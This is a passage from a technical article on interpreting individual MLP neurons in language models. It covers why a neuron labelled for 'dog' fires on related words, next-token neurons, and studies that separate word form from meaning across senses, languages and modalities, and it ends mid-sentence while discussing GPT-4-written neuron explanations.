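| "dog" | four related words | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |

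In the same context, the neuron's activation is always exactly 1 higher on "dog" than on "leash", which has a smaller pet component. But the neuron fires as strongly on "the" in a pet text as on "leash" by itself, and more strongly on "leash" after the four related words than on "dog" alone. If a collection of text used "leash" often in articles about pets and "dog" only a few times, mostly in passing, a list of the neuron's strongest examples could include many uses of "leash" and none of "dog". A reader might wrongly conclude from that list that the neuron prefers "leash", so a fair comparison of the two words has to keep the earlier text fixed.

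When the six cases are equally common, the token accounts for 55% of the variance in the neuron's output, the context for 37%, and the interaction between them for 8%. The interaction comes entirely from "the" with no earlier text, where the neuron outputs zero instead of −1.5.

The threshold can hide the token's contribution. If the neuron subtracts 3.2 instead of 1.5, neither "dog" nor "leash" activates it alone, and neither does "the" in the pet text. "Leash" in the pet text still produces an activation of 0.8. Half of the neuron's input there comes from the word itself, so if a neuron doesn't activate on an isolated word, that doesn't prove that only the context matters.

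The example assumes a favorable case, in which 80% of the attention weight falls on four related words. With a weight of 0.05 each, the four words would add only 0.5, and "the" would not activate the neuron. If a head spreads its weight over hundreds of tokens, activating the neuron takes many related words, although the contributions of several heads can add up. The example also assumes that attention preserves the pet component. In a real model, each head first multiplies the earlier vectors by learned matrices, which may remove or strengthen this component.

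More basically, attention can't explain a strong response to "leash" when no related word comes before it. In the kennel sentence, "kennel" comes after "leash", so a left-to-right model has processed only "She hung the" before it reaches "leash", and those words suggest little about pets. If the neuron fires on "leash" in that sentence, the word itself must account for most of the activation. To look for the influence of context, it would be better to measure the neuron's activation on "beside the", just before "kennel", because "leash" comes before those words.

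### Firing before the word

Some neurons help predict the headword instead of detecting it, so they fire on whatever token comes just before it. A "dog" neuron might fire on "old" in *You can't teach an old*, because "dog" is likely to follow. It might also fire on "guide" or "hot". When the model reads "dog" itself, it has already made that prediction, so the neuron may be silent.

The clearest example is a neuron for "an" in GPT-2 Large. Researchers studied how the model chooses between "a" and "an", which depends on a word it has not yet written. They used a prompt about picking fruit in which "an" was the likely next word when the fruit was an apple, and "a" was more likely when it was a lemon. They then reran the lemon prompt with the activation of a single neuron in layer 31 copied from the apple prompt. This restored 50% of the original difference between the scores for "an" and "a".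 Copying the activations of that layer's entire MLP block restored 49%, so the rest of the block made almost no difference.

The neuron promotes "an" in many contexts, not only those involving fruit. Across about 10 million tokens of varied text, the higher its activation, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. Its output weights also have a larger dot product with the embedding of "an" than with any other token's. Its input weights point partly along the same embedding, which suggests that the neuron strengthens a prediction that earlier layers have begun. The headword's own embedding could also contribute to the neuron's input, so such neurons may not all ignore their headwords.

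One output neuron can also promote several related words. A neuron in layer 28 of the same model promotes both "though" and "however". Someone who took "though" as its headword would find it firing where "though" is neither present nor about to appear. A "dog" neuron with the same pattern would fire before "puppy" or "hound".

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, call these *next-token neurons* and look for them with a simple score. For neuron $i$, it is the largest dot product between the neuron's output weights and any token's embedding:

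$$s_i = \max_t \; w^{\,i}_{\text{out}} \cdot e_t$$

In GPT-2 Large, the neuron with the highest score for a token is usually in one of the later layers. Neo and colleagues took the 40 highest-scoring neurons from each of the last five layers and found the 20 prompts, out of 10,000, that activated each neuron most. To find the attention heads responsible for the activation, they took the dot product between each head's output and the neuron's input weights.

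Different heads sometimes activated the same neuron in different contexts. For a neuron that predicts "number", one head was active in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another in phrases about identification, such as "passport number". For a neuron that predicts "as", one head was active before the second "as" in "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". The heads pass information from the earlier text to the neuron, which then raises the score of one word.

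It is less clear how common such neat patterns are. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active, then use only that description to predict the head's activity on new prompts. The average score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, where guessing would give about 0.5. A few heads scored much higher, but most descriptions helped little. Some heads may respond to a mixture of contexts that has no short description, or GPT-4 may have missed the pattern.

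Newer models have similar neurons. A neuron in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B fires before forms of "be" and some other verbs. Its activation is negative before "'m" in English and "siano" in Italian but positive before "zijn" in Dutch, so a search for large positive activations alone would miss the English and Italian cases. In *Language Model Circuits*, this neuron contributes to predicting the verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" through its activation at "cars". The most important neurons at the subject are generally in middle layers and respond to whether the noun is singular or plural, while those at "cars" are in very late layers and respond to whether the coming verb is singular or plural.

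The same study found a neuron in layer 23 that fires on "is" in texts about state capitals. The researchers multiplied this neuron's activation by values between 0 and 2 in 50 questions like the one about Dallas, and in most cases they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron therefore affects whether the model gives a capital, not which capital it gives. It is less certain what activates the neuron, because every question contains the word "capital". The neuron might respond to that earlier word, and not only to the model being about to name a city.

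Preparation for the next word doesn't explain the kennel sentence well, because after *She hung the leash*, the next word is much more likely to be "on" than "dog". A neuron that fires only when "dog" is likely to come next should not fire there. It might fire on the final "the" in *She put the leash on the*, and in a list of top examples that could look like a response to the nearby word "leash". To tell the difference, one has to check which token has the high activation.

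### Another neuron for the headword

Most of these explanations allow the neuron to fire on "dog" too. The neuron described at the start, which outputs 3 on "leash" and 0 on "dog", is harder to explain. One possible reason is that another neuron already detects "dog", so this one only has to detect the related words.

Neurons in the same layer take their input from the stream at the same time, so one cannot switch another off. A neuron in an earlier layer can switch off a later one by changing the stream. In the invented example, suppose an early detector fires on "dog" and subtracts 2 from the pet component. On "dog", the later neuron receives $3 - 2 = 1$, which is below its threshold of 1.5, so it outputs nothing. On "leash", the detector does not fire and the later neuron still outputs 0.5, so it now responds to the related word but not to the headword.

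Most token detectors in OPT seem to subtract the signal of the token they detect, which gives some support to the first half of this mechanism. But nobody seems to have shown that this subtraction stops a later MLP neuron from activating on its headword. For that to happen, the subtraction would have to affect the direction that the later neuron responds to. A detector could instead remove what is specific to "dog" and leave the pet component unchanged.

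The idea is appealing largely because researchers have described a similar effect, called *feature absorption*, in sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder's training penalty discourages two features from being active when one would do. Ordinary language-model training has no such penalty on MLP neurons, so there is no obvious pressure for a neuron that responds to pet words to stay inactive on "dog" because another neuron is already active. The autoencoder result is therefore weak evidence about neurons.

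A simpler explanation is that the neuron was given the wrong headword. A neuron that fires on "leash", "kennel" and "collar" but not on "dog" might detect equipment for animals. Ablating the detector suspected of suppressing the neuron would help to decide between the explanations. If the neuron then starts to fire on "dog", the detector was suppressing it. If it stays silent, a wrong headword is the more likely explanation, although some other neuron could still be suppressing it.

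### Overlap by accident

Because of superposition, a neuron can respond to "dog" and to "leash" for unrelated reasons. "Leash" would then be one of many odd triggers, and its connection with "dog" would be a coincidence.

Incidental similarity between embeddings is probably too small to activate the neuron by itself. In most of the models where Guha found nearly unrelated embeddings, the boundary of incidental similarity is a cosine of about 0.09 or less. Suppose the neuron in the invented example reads exactly the direction of the "dog" embedding, and all embeddings have the same length. A token whose embedding has a cosine of 0.09 with that direction then contributes 0.27, while "dog" contributes 3 and the threshold is 1.5. A strong accidental response more likely comes from the neuron's own weights, which may combine two unrelated directions.

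The GPT-2 XL neuron that responds to both tobacco and Croatia could be such a case. The tokens that activate it most strongly include "whiskey", "caramel", "nicotine", "Denmark", "Hungary" and "Finland". Pichat and colleagues warn against calling such mixtures accidental too quickly, because a neuron may represent a category that helps predict text but that people have no word for. However, one can invent a connection between almost any two lists, so the claim becomes testable only when someone describes the category well enough to predict which other tokens activate the neuron.

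A neuron that responds to extra words by coincidence should respond to unrelated words much more often than related ones. Suppose that 200 of a model's 50,000 tokens are related to dogs, and that a "dog" neuron also responds to 100 other tokens at random. On average, only 0.4 of these would be related to dogs, and the chance of three or more is about 0.8%. If the neuron responds to "leash", "kennel" and "collar", coincidence looks like an unlikely explanation.

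The calculation is valid only if nobody chose the neuron because of those words. In a layer of 6,400 neurons that all behaved like this one, each with its own headword and a similar number of related tokens, about 50 would respond to three or more related words by chance. A researcher who searched the whole layer and reported the most striking examples could easily include some of these chance cases. It is safer to choose the neuron first and then test it on a list of related words drawn up beforehand and an equally long list of unrelated words of similar frequency.

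The size of the activations might also help. Pichat and colleagues report that Haider and colleagues (2025) found a neuron's activations for different concepts fall into separate ranges with little overlap. If "dog" always gave activations near 6 and "leash" always near 3, this might suggest two separate concepts. But "leash" could also give 3 because it has a smaller pet component. In their own data, Pichat and colleagues found that the different groups of tokens that activate a neuron overlap in activation strength. However, they used average activations in two early layers, while Haider and colleagues used text classification data.

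### Telling the explanations apart

Five tests distinguish most of the explanations. The first presents "leash" without related context, after a short neutral opening, because some neurons respond to the first few positions of any text. The second puts "leash" in a text about something else, such as an auditor's list of office supplies. If the neuron responds equally in both, it is probably responding to the word itself.

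The third test looks at the neuron's activation on a function word in a text about pets, using a sentence where "dog" is unlikely to come next. In *The vet put a collar on the*, the neuron might fire on the last "the" because of "vet" and "collar", or because "dog" is a likely next word. In *The kennel roof leaked, so the vet moved the puppies to the*, the next word is probably a place, so a strong activation on the final "the" suggests that the neuron is responding to the earlier words rather than predicting "dog".

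The fourth test is "dog" by itself, and the fifth is a text where "dog" is the likely next word but no other pet word appears, such as *You can't teach an old*. Comparing responses to the fifth text and the kennel roof sentence distinguishes a neuron that responds to pet words from one that helps predict "dog". The two are easy to confuse because "dog" is usually most likely in texts about pets.

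A label that is too narrow, a shared direction and an accidental overlap give similar results in all five tests, so telling them apart requires testing more words. If the label is too narrow and the neuron responds to a wider category, "dog" should not stand out from the category's other members. If the cause is a shared direction, other words with the same component should also activate the neuron, though often less strongly than "dog" does. If the overlap is accidental, unrelated words should activate the neuron about as often as related ones. Replacing "leash" with a synonym such as "lead" would also help show whether the neuron responds to spelling or meaning, although "lead" has other senses that could confuse the result.

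The table shows the result expected if each explanation applied alone, and it uses "wider category" to mean a group of words, not a topic. A real neuron may fit more than one row. The neuron in the invented example fires on "leash" alone because of a shared direction, and on "the" in a pet text because of attention. It is therefore better to record the size of each activation than just whether the neuron fires.

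| Explanation | "leash" alone | "leash" in an unrelated text | "the" in a pet text | "dog" alone | "dog" likely next, no pet words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is too narrow | Fires | Fires | Silent | Fires, but no more than for other members of the category | Silent |
| The embeddings share a direction | Fires, often less than on "dog" | Fires about as much as alone | Silent | Fires | Silent |
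| Attention has gathered related words | Silent or weak | Silent or weak | Fires | Silent or weak | Silent |
| The neuron prepares the headword | Silent | Silent | Silent, unless "dog" is likely next | Usually silent | Fires |
| Another neuron has taken over the headword | Fires | Fires | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| The overlap is an accident | Fires | Fires | Silent | Fires | Silent |

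## Testing word form against word meaning

A neuron that fires on "bank" near both "loan" and "river" may be responding only to the word form, but the usual measures would count it as polysemantic because the two meanings are unrelated. The "dog" neuron that fires on "leash" may instead be responding to the connected meanings of two different words. Separating form from meaning requires varying each while the other stays fixed. Ait Hou and Hwa did this with ambiguous words and synonyms, and concluded that shared word forms account for a substantial part of the polysemanticity found by current measures.

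### Crossing words with senses

Ait Hou and Hwa took their sentences from SemCor, a collection of American texts from the 1960s in which people labelled words with their senses. The labels follow WordNet, a database that lists the senses of English words and arranges them by kind, so that "dog" falls under "animal". They began with 494 nouns and verbs that had at least two well-attested senses. They dropped 31 common verbs such as "have" and "go", whose listed senses differ more in grammar than in meaning, and removed duplicate sentences and fragments. This left 407 words, with 5 to 15 sentences per sense (10.3 on average).

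They then paired the sentences in four ways. The examples here are invented:

| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" near "loan", in two sentences | "bank" near "loan" and "bank" near "river" |
| **Different word** | "bank" near "loan" and a synonym such as "lender" | "bank" near "loan" and an unrelated word |

For each pair, they used cosine similarity to compare the activations of a layer's MLP neurons at the two target words. They ran about 40,700 pairs of each kind except synonyms. Only 251 words had a synonym that occurred often enough, which gave about 12,500 synonym pairs. The nine models ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, and two, BERT and ELECTRA, read text in both directions.

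In all nine models, activations were most similar for two uses of a word in the same sense, followed by two uses of a word in different senses, then synonyms, then unrelated words. Sharing a word therefore made activations more alike than sharing a meaning did.

Ait Hou and Hwa got the same ranking in GPT-2 when they compared which neurons were active instead of how active they were, and concluded that word form affects which neurons fire. But they counted a neuron as active if the size of its activation was above the median for that sentence, so half of a layer's neurons are always active. For two unrelated sentences, a third of the neurons active in either one would be active in both by chance. The neurons discussed so far fire far more rarely, so this result may be weak evidence about them.

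### The lexical contribution ratio

To express the comparison as one number, write $M$ for the average similarity of each kind of pair, with a subscript for what the two words share. The *lexical contribution ratio* is

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{word}} - M_{\text{sense}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

The ratio is the amount by which word pairs with a shared form score higher than pairs with a shared meaning, divided by the full range of scores, from unrelated words to the same word in the same sense. In GPT-2 Small, it falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, with a slight rise between the eighth and tenth layers. In ELECTRA, it drops to 0.25 halfway through the network and then rises to 0.54.

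The name suggests that $R_{\text{lex}}$ is the share of the overlap that word form contributes, but it isn't quite that. Subtracting $M_{\text{neither}}$ from both terms of the numerator changes nothing and makes this easier to see:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{(M_{\text{word}} - M_{\text{neither}}) - (M_{\text{sense}} - M_{\text{neither}})}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

The first bracket is the effect of sharing a word, the second is the effect of sharing a meaning, and the ratio is the difference between them. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 when both word and meaning are shared, 0.6 when only the word is shared, 0.6 when only the meaning is shared, and 0.3 when neither is shared. The ratio is zero, although sharing a word doubles the similarity. A low ratio means that form and meaning matter about equally. A fall from 0.74 to 0.29 could come from a weaker effect of form, a stronger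 effect of meaning, or both.

A second version of the ratio replaces $M_{\text{sense}}$ with $M_{\text{neither}}$ in the numerator. Unlike the first, this version measures the effect of form as a share of the range. It also needs no synonyms, so it covers all 407 words. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the two versions change similarly across the layers.

### What the embeddings already explain

Both senses of "bank" start from the same embedding, so they overlap before the network computes anything. Ait Hou and Hwa therefore also calculated the ratio for the bare embeddings. They argue that a higher ratio in the MLP neurons would show that the network adds to the effect of word form already present in the embeddings.

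The baseline contains no information about senses at all. If both sentences use the same form of the word, the two embeddings are identical and their similarity is 1, whatever the senses. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{1 - M_{\text{sense}}}{1 - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

This depends only on how much more alike the embeddings of synonyms are than those of unrelated words. For GPT-2 it is 0.713, which means that synonyms cover roughly 29% of the distance from unrelated words to identical ones. (Inflected forms such as "walks" and "walked" make the real calculation less tidy.)

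| Model | Bare embeddings | First layer | Lowest layer value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.290 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.720 | 0.751 | 0.270 |
| BERT | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.209 |
| ELECTRA | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.250 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.288 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.250 |

All six left-to-right models with a published baseline pass the test in their first layer, five of them by only 0.015 to 0.031 and Llama 2 13B by 0.096. BERT and ELECTRA fail. In both GPT-2 models, the ratio drops below the baseline in the second layer and stays there. By the sixth layer, the ratio is far below the baseline in Pythia-12B (0.52) and Llama 2 13B (0.41).

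Even the small rise in the first layer can be explained by the neurons' thresholds cutting off weak responses, which makes different words overlap less without making any neuron more sensitive to word form. For example, suppose the embeddings have similarities of 1 for the same word, 0.5 for synonyms and 0.3 for unrelated words, which gives a ratio of 0.71 (0.5/0.7). If the thresholds lower the last two similarities to 0.4 and 0.2, the ratio rises to 0.75 (0.6/0.8).

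So by the study's own criterion, the effect comes largely from the embeddings, and later layers reduce it. This weakens the claim that the network amplifies word form. The practical warning still holds, because a neuron that fires on both senses of "bank" may be an ordinary token detector wherever the overlap came from, and calling it polysemantic would be a mistake.

### Verbs and related senses

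The design assumes that the text the model has processed so far is enough to determine which sense is meant, which is often false for a left-to-right model. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models distinguish word senses, using sentence pairs in which an adjective settles the sense of each noun ("marinated lamb", "friendly lamb") and a later phrase settles the sense of each verb ("broke the promise"). They left out the verbs because a Pythia model has no access to "promise" when it processes "broke", and this left 504 of the 672 pairs.

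Of Ait Hou and Hwa's 407 words, 62% are verbs, as are 69% of the 251 with synonyms. When the words that determine a word's sense come after it, a left-to-right model has little basis for telling its senses apart, so the resulting overlap reflects missing information rather than a neuron that ignores meaning. In GPT-2, the gap between same-sense and different-sense pairs of one word was larger for nouns than for verbs at every layer. Both kinds of pair share the word, so word form can't produce this gap, although Ait Hou and Hwa interpret the larger gap as a stronger effect of form in nouns. The gap reflects the effect of sense and context, which is smaller for verbs, as one would expect if the words that determine a verb's sense often come after it.

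Verbs can't be the whole explanation, though. Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the test on CoarseWSD-20, a set of Wikipedia sentences for 20 ambiguous nouns, and GPT-2's ratio was higher there, falling from 0.98 to 0.57. A noun's meaning can also depend on later text, as in "the bank of the river". The synonyms may also be a problem, because CoarseWSD-20 labels senses only for its own 20 nouns. A synonym taken from another article could appear in a sense the two words don't share, which would lower the similarity of the synonym pairs and make the effect of form look stronger.

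A further difficulty is that two senses of one word can be related. Ait Hou and Hwa chose senses with low Wu–Palmer similarity, which scores two senses by how specific their nearest shared category in WordNet is. The average similarity was 0.16, and the upper limit was 0.50. This excludes senses of the same kind, but two senses of different kinds can still be associated with the same things. "Lamb" the animal and "lamb" the meat fall under different categories, yet both are associated with farms, slaughter and sheep.

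Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, compared Wu–Palmer scores with human ratings of 659 word pairs. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.62 with similarity (as in "dog" and "wolf") but −0.37 with relatedness (as in "dog" and "bone"). A low Wu–Palmer score is therefore no evidence that two senses are unrelated. Any neuron that responds to sheep farming could fire on both senses of "lamb", and the ratio would include that overlap as an effect of the word's form.

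### Neurons that separate the senses

The ratio describes a whole layer. For single neurons, the study uses the Sense Selectivity Index, which is the difference between a neuron's average activations on two senses of a word, divided by the pooled standard deviation. A neuron counts as *sense-selective* if its index is above 2 and *sense-blind* if it is below 0.5. In every layer of the two GPT-2 models, BERT and ELECTRA, fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective. Ait Hou and Hwa class 67.3% of the neurons they examined as sense-blind and interpret them as *form detectors*, which respond to a word regardless of its meaning.

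With so few sentences, both figures need comparing with chance. Imagine a neuron whose activations on the two senses follow the same bell curve. With five sentences per sense, the smallest number in the study, its index would still exceed 2 about 1.3% of the time, which is more than the share of neurons reported as sense-selective. Most words had more sentences, however, and the chance rate drops quickly:

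| Sentences per sense | Index above 2 by chance | Index below 0.5 by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 72% |
| 15 | under 0.001% | 82% |

The overall rate expected by chance depends on how the number of sentences per sense varies across words. The average was 10.3, so in the worst case nearly half the words had five sentences per sense and the rest had fifteen, which would produce a chance rate of about 0.6%. GPT-2's rate was between 0.72% and 0.88%, depending on the layer, so under these assumptions at least some of its sense-selective neurons are real. The rate in ELECTRA's last layer, 0.49%, is within the range that chance could explain. Actual activations don't follow a bell curve, so it would be safer to shuffle the sense labels and count how many neurons still pass.

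The last column of the table is a bigger problem for the form detectors. With ten sentences per sense, about 72% of neurons would have an index below 0.5 even if none distinguished the senses. The reported 67.3% is close to that, as one would expect if most neurons separate the senses weakly or not at all. The figure doesn't show which is true of any single neuron.

A low index also doesn't show that a neuron detects the word. A neuron that never fires on "bank", or one that responds only to whether the previous token was a comma, may have an index near zero. Calling a neuron a form detector requires showing that it fires more on "bank" than on other words in similar sentences.

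### Probing and ablation

Ait Hou and Hwa next tested whether the two groups of neurons predict a word's sense. A probe given the sense-selective neurons was right more than 90% of the time, while one given sense-blind neurons was near chance. This result follows partly from how the groups were defined. If a neuron's averages on two senses are two standard deviations apart and its values for each sense follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the averages sorts about 84% of the sentences correctly. Combining two such neurons with independent noise raises this to 92%.

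High accuracy is therefore informative only on sentences that were not used to choose the neurons. If all the sentences were used, neurons that passed by chance would inflate the test accuracy, even if the probe itself had separate training and test sets. Selection alone is less likely to produce the poor result for sense-blind neurons, because many weak signals can add up. A hundred independent neurons with an index of 0.25 each could, in principle, sort the senses about as well as one neuron with an index of 2.5.

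Ait Hou and Hwa's ablation test measured whether GPT-2 gave higher probability to words that fit the correct sense of an ambiguous word, such as "loan" and "account" for a financial bank, or "river" and "shore" for a riverbank. The intact model did so 73% of the time. Ablating sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while ablating sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than one. The test used held-out sentences, so neurons that had seemed sense-selective only by chance would have worked against the hypothesis.

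The small loss from the sense-blind group is unsurprising, since those neurons add nearly the same thing to the stream for both senses. The 8-point loss is the main finding, but it still leaves the model at about 65%, which suggests that much of its knowledge of the sense lies elsewhere, in neurons with a lower index or in attention. Ait Hou and Hwa also examined ten words separately at one layer and found that ablating sense-selective neurons was between 5 and 72 times more targeted at one sense than ablating sense-blind ones. The overall effects on prediction were small, which they attribute to removing only about 150 neurons.

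### Removing the word-form directions

If word form occupies a few directions in activation space, removing them should preserve the meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa used the synonym pairs to find such directions, then projected them out by subtracting each activation vector's component along each direction. Each direction is a mixture of many neurons, so removing 20 directions is not the same as ablating 20 neurons.

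Removing 20 directions, less than 1% of the total, lowered the lexical contribution ratio from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia-1B, averaged over layers. GPT-2's starting value is oddly high, since the ratios published for its individual layers average 0.48. With 50 removed, synonyms became more similar than two senses of one word, and the ratio turned negative. A negative ratio shows only that sharing a meaning now matters more than sharing a word, but Ait Hou and Hwa take it to mean that the effect of word form is gone.

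There is also an error somewhere in these results. In GPT-2, the gap between the same-word pairs and the synonym pairs is supposed to shrink from 0.119 to −0.028 when 50 directions are removed. But the reported changes are a *rise* of 0.031 for the same-word pairs and a *fall* of 0.116 for the synonyms, and those would widen the gap:

$$0.119 + 0.031 + 0.116 = 0.266$$

With both signs reversed, the sum is $0.119 - 0.031 - 0.116 = -0.028$, exactly the published gap. The figures for Pythia-1B have the same problem, and reversing the signs fixes them too, to within rounding. The most likely explanation is that the signs of the changes are wrong and the gaps are right. If so, the study's explanation of the changes is also wrong, because it explains a rise in same-word similarity that didn't happen. Ait Hou and Hwa do report that filtering out these directions made word senses easier to tell apart,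 which is some independent evidence that the removal worked as intended.

They also tried to find the directions without sense labels, by replacing the synonyms with each word's nearest neighbours in GPT-2's embedding table. The resulting set of directions overlapped with the original at 0.19 to 0.25, which is well above the 0.026 for random directions but far too low for it to replace the original.

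### Synonyms and associated words

None of the four conditions pairs a word with an associated one, such as "dog" with "leash". A neuron that responds to the meaning of "dog" should also respond to a near-synonym such as "hound", and if it doesn't, that counts against the label. But a neuron could represent the meaning of "dog" perfectly and not respond to "leash", because a leash isn't a dog. In this sense, synonyms are a stricter test than associated words of whether a neuron encodes meaning.

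Synonyms share few neurons, but associated words don't necessarily share even fewer, because overlap may not depend only on similarity of meaning. "Dog" and "leash" occur in the same texts, so a neuron that adds up pet words from the earlier text could fire on both. Two synonyms in unrelated sentences would lack this shared context. The low overlap between synonyms therefore doesn't make it less likely that a neuron that responds to "dog" also responds to "leash". The high overlap between two uses of one word can't explain such a response either, because "dog" and "leash" have no form in common.

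Comparing whole layers can also miss a single shared neuron, just as comparing whole embeddings can miss a shared direction. If "dog" and "leash" both activated one pet-related neuron among several thousand, and their activations had nothing else in common, the cosine similarity between those activations could be close to that of unrelated words.

In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an angry voice activates the same MLP neurons as the sentence "The speaker feels angry" in models that take in both sound and text. The recording and the sentence describe the same emotion, but the recording need not contain the word "angry". The cosine similarity of activations across all neurons barely distinguished matching pairs from mismatched ones. For emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, whether the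 labels matched explained 0.9% of the variation in similarity.

The researchers then averaged each neuron's activation for a label, subtracted its average over the other labels, and kept only the 100 or 200 neurons with the largest difference. For these sets, the match explained 25% of the variation in overlap. The neurons shared by voice and text also affect the model's answers. Shifting those for "happy" in a direction computed from text alone could make Qwen2.5-Omni answer "happy" for every silent recording. It gave that answer for 20% of them without the shift, and for at most 45% when the researchers shifted equally many random neurons.

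This result can be consistent with Ait Hou and Hwa's, though the two seem opposed, because most neurons in a layer can respond to word form while a few respond to meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much all the neurons in a layer have in common at one word, whereas Lin and colleagues looked for the neurons that best separate one emotion from a few others and averaged over a whole description. Lin and colleagues tested only five emotions in simple sentences, however, so neurons that separate "angry" from "happy" need not respond to anger as such. They might respond to unpleasant things in general, apart from the few that also have to separate "angry" from "sad" and "disgusted".

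A direct test of the "dog" neuron would add a fifth condition: word pairs that are associated but not similar, in sentences with no other pet words. Xiao and colleagues trained a scorer on 71,346 word pairs that rates similarity and relatedness separately, which could help choose such pairs. Its ratings correlate with human judgements at 0.67 for similarity and 0.51 for relatedness, so a person would still have to check the list.

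### The same concept in another language

Translating a word also keeps its meaning and changes its form, often more than a synonym does. "House" and "casa" have no letter in the same position, and Chinese uses a different script. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, used translations to follow concept neurons through the training of BLOOM, a family of left-to-right models trained on many languages. Their main model had 560 million parameters, and they checked the results on a larger BLOOM model and on a small one they trained themselves.

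They chose 200 concepts, each a WordNet sense, such as "earthquake", "joy" and "kitchen". For each concept, they collected 100 to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with it and 1,000 sentences without it, then machine-translated these into the other languages. They recorded a neuron's highest activation at any token in each sentence and measured how well this number separated the two groups, using *average precision*, which is 1 if every sentence with the concept ranks above every sentence without it.

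For each concept, they compared the 500 best neurons in one language with the 500 best in another. Early in training, the two lists had little in common. By the end, they shared about a sixth of their neurons, or more than 80, averaged over concepts and language pairs. Two random lists would share only two or three, because the model has roughly 100,000 MLP neurons.

It's hard to tell whether an overlap of a sixth is large. Even two lists from the same language would differ if they came from different sentences, because many neurons have nearly equal scores. The overlap between two halves of the English data would give a fairer upper limit than 100%.

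Comparing layers helps separate responses to word form from responses to meaning. In the untrained network, the first layer already contained the largest share of the best neurons. This network had not learned the concept of an earthquake, but its neurons responded differently to different tokens, which was enough to make some of them useful predictors wherever the word "earthquake" appeared. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a neuron represents a concept. After training, the first layers still had many high-scoring neurons, but few of these were shared between languages. Most of the shared neurons were in layers 10 to 17 of 24. This is the expected pattern if early neurons respond to words and some middle-layer neurons respond to the meaning those words share.

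Shared spelling could account for part of the overlap, since names and numbers often stay the same in translation. The neuron scores were more alike among languages that use the Latin alphabet. But the scores were also very similar among the study's four Dravidian languages, including Tamil and Telugu, although each of the four has its own script.

Riemenschneider and Frank then used the neurons to steer the model. They took the 500 best neurons for a concept in Spanish, fixed each at its median value for sentences with that concept, and generated text from an empty prompt. After 10,000 training steps, fixing the neurons for "earthquake" made the model produce Spanish text about tremors and volcanoes. After 400,000 steps, the same procedure produced mostly English text, including a report of strong earthquakes in Japan.

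The neurons apparently no longer encoded the language along with the concept. English was the most common language in BLOOM's training data, so the model may default to it when nothing specifies another. Only the output language was counted systematically, in 100 texts for each concept at each stage. The evidence that the texts stayed on topic consists of examples, some stronger than others. Neurons for "earthquake" from the Chinese data led to an English passage about a city facing no obvious risk, which is at best loosely related to earthquakes.

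The main weakness of the evidence for the "dog" neuron is that it uses each neuron's highest activation anywhere in the sentence. A neuron that fires on "magnitude" or "rubble" and never on "earthquake" could be among the 500 best, because those words are common in sentences about earthquakes and rare elsewhere. Translating the sentences doesn't solve this problem. The Spanish version of a sentence about a dog on a leash still contains both "perro" and "correa", so a neuron for leashes could pass as a dog neuron in every language. Recording the activation at each of these words, in sentences that contain only one of them, would distinguish the two kinds of neuron.

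## What written explanations of neurons capture and miss

Language models have too many neurons for people to describe by hand, so researchers often have another model write the descriptions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Most of the descriptions predicted the neurons' activations poorly. Even a description that predicts activations accurately can fail to show whether a neuron responds to a word or to the text around it.

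### Explain, simulate, score

The method has four steps, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe in notes for a university class:

1. Run the model on 50,000 texts, record the neuron's activation at every token, and keep the 20 texts that activate it most.
2. Show GPT-4 texts from this set, with the activations, and ask for a short description of what the neuron fires on.
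3. Give only the description to a second copy of GPT-4, the *simulator*, which predicts the neuron's activation at every token in a set of test texts.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the description's score.

According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the recorded activations, GPT-4 wrote a neuron's description from only five 64-token texts.

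A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. Squaring the score gives the share of the neuron's variance that the predictions could explain after rescaling. The average score was 0.15, or about 2% of the variance. OpenAI, where the team worked, reports that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, or at least 64% of the variance.

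Scores were lower in deeper layers, and the average for layer 10 of 48 was 0.147. This agrees with other evidence that neurons in later layers depend more on context, but a low score can have other causes. The neuron may be polysemantic, GPT-4 may have missed the pattern, or the simulator may have predicted activations poorly from a good description.

Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for directions that are easier to describe than its neurons. They had GPT-4 describe a direction, adjusted the direction to better fit the simulator's predictions, and repeated both steps. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions scored 0.718 on average. The size of the gain suggests that single neurons are often the wrong unit to describe, although a search that optimises the score is bound to raise it.

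### The lookup table

Bills and colleagues compared predictions based on the descriptions with predictions from a table of the neuron's average activation on each token. For "leash", the table always predicts the neuron's average activation on "leash", regardless of the earlier text. They also had GPT-4 describe the table's highest entries, which helps show how much accuracy is lost when a short description replaces the numbers.

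In the notation used earlier, the table predicts $E[a \mid \text{token}]$. If its averages are accurate and the test texts resemble those used to build it, its score is

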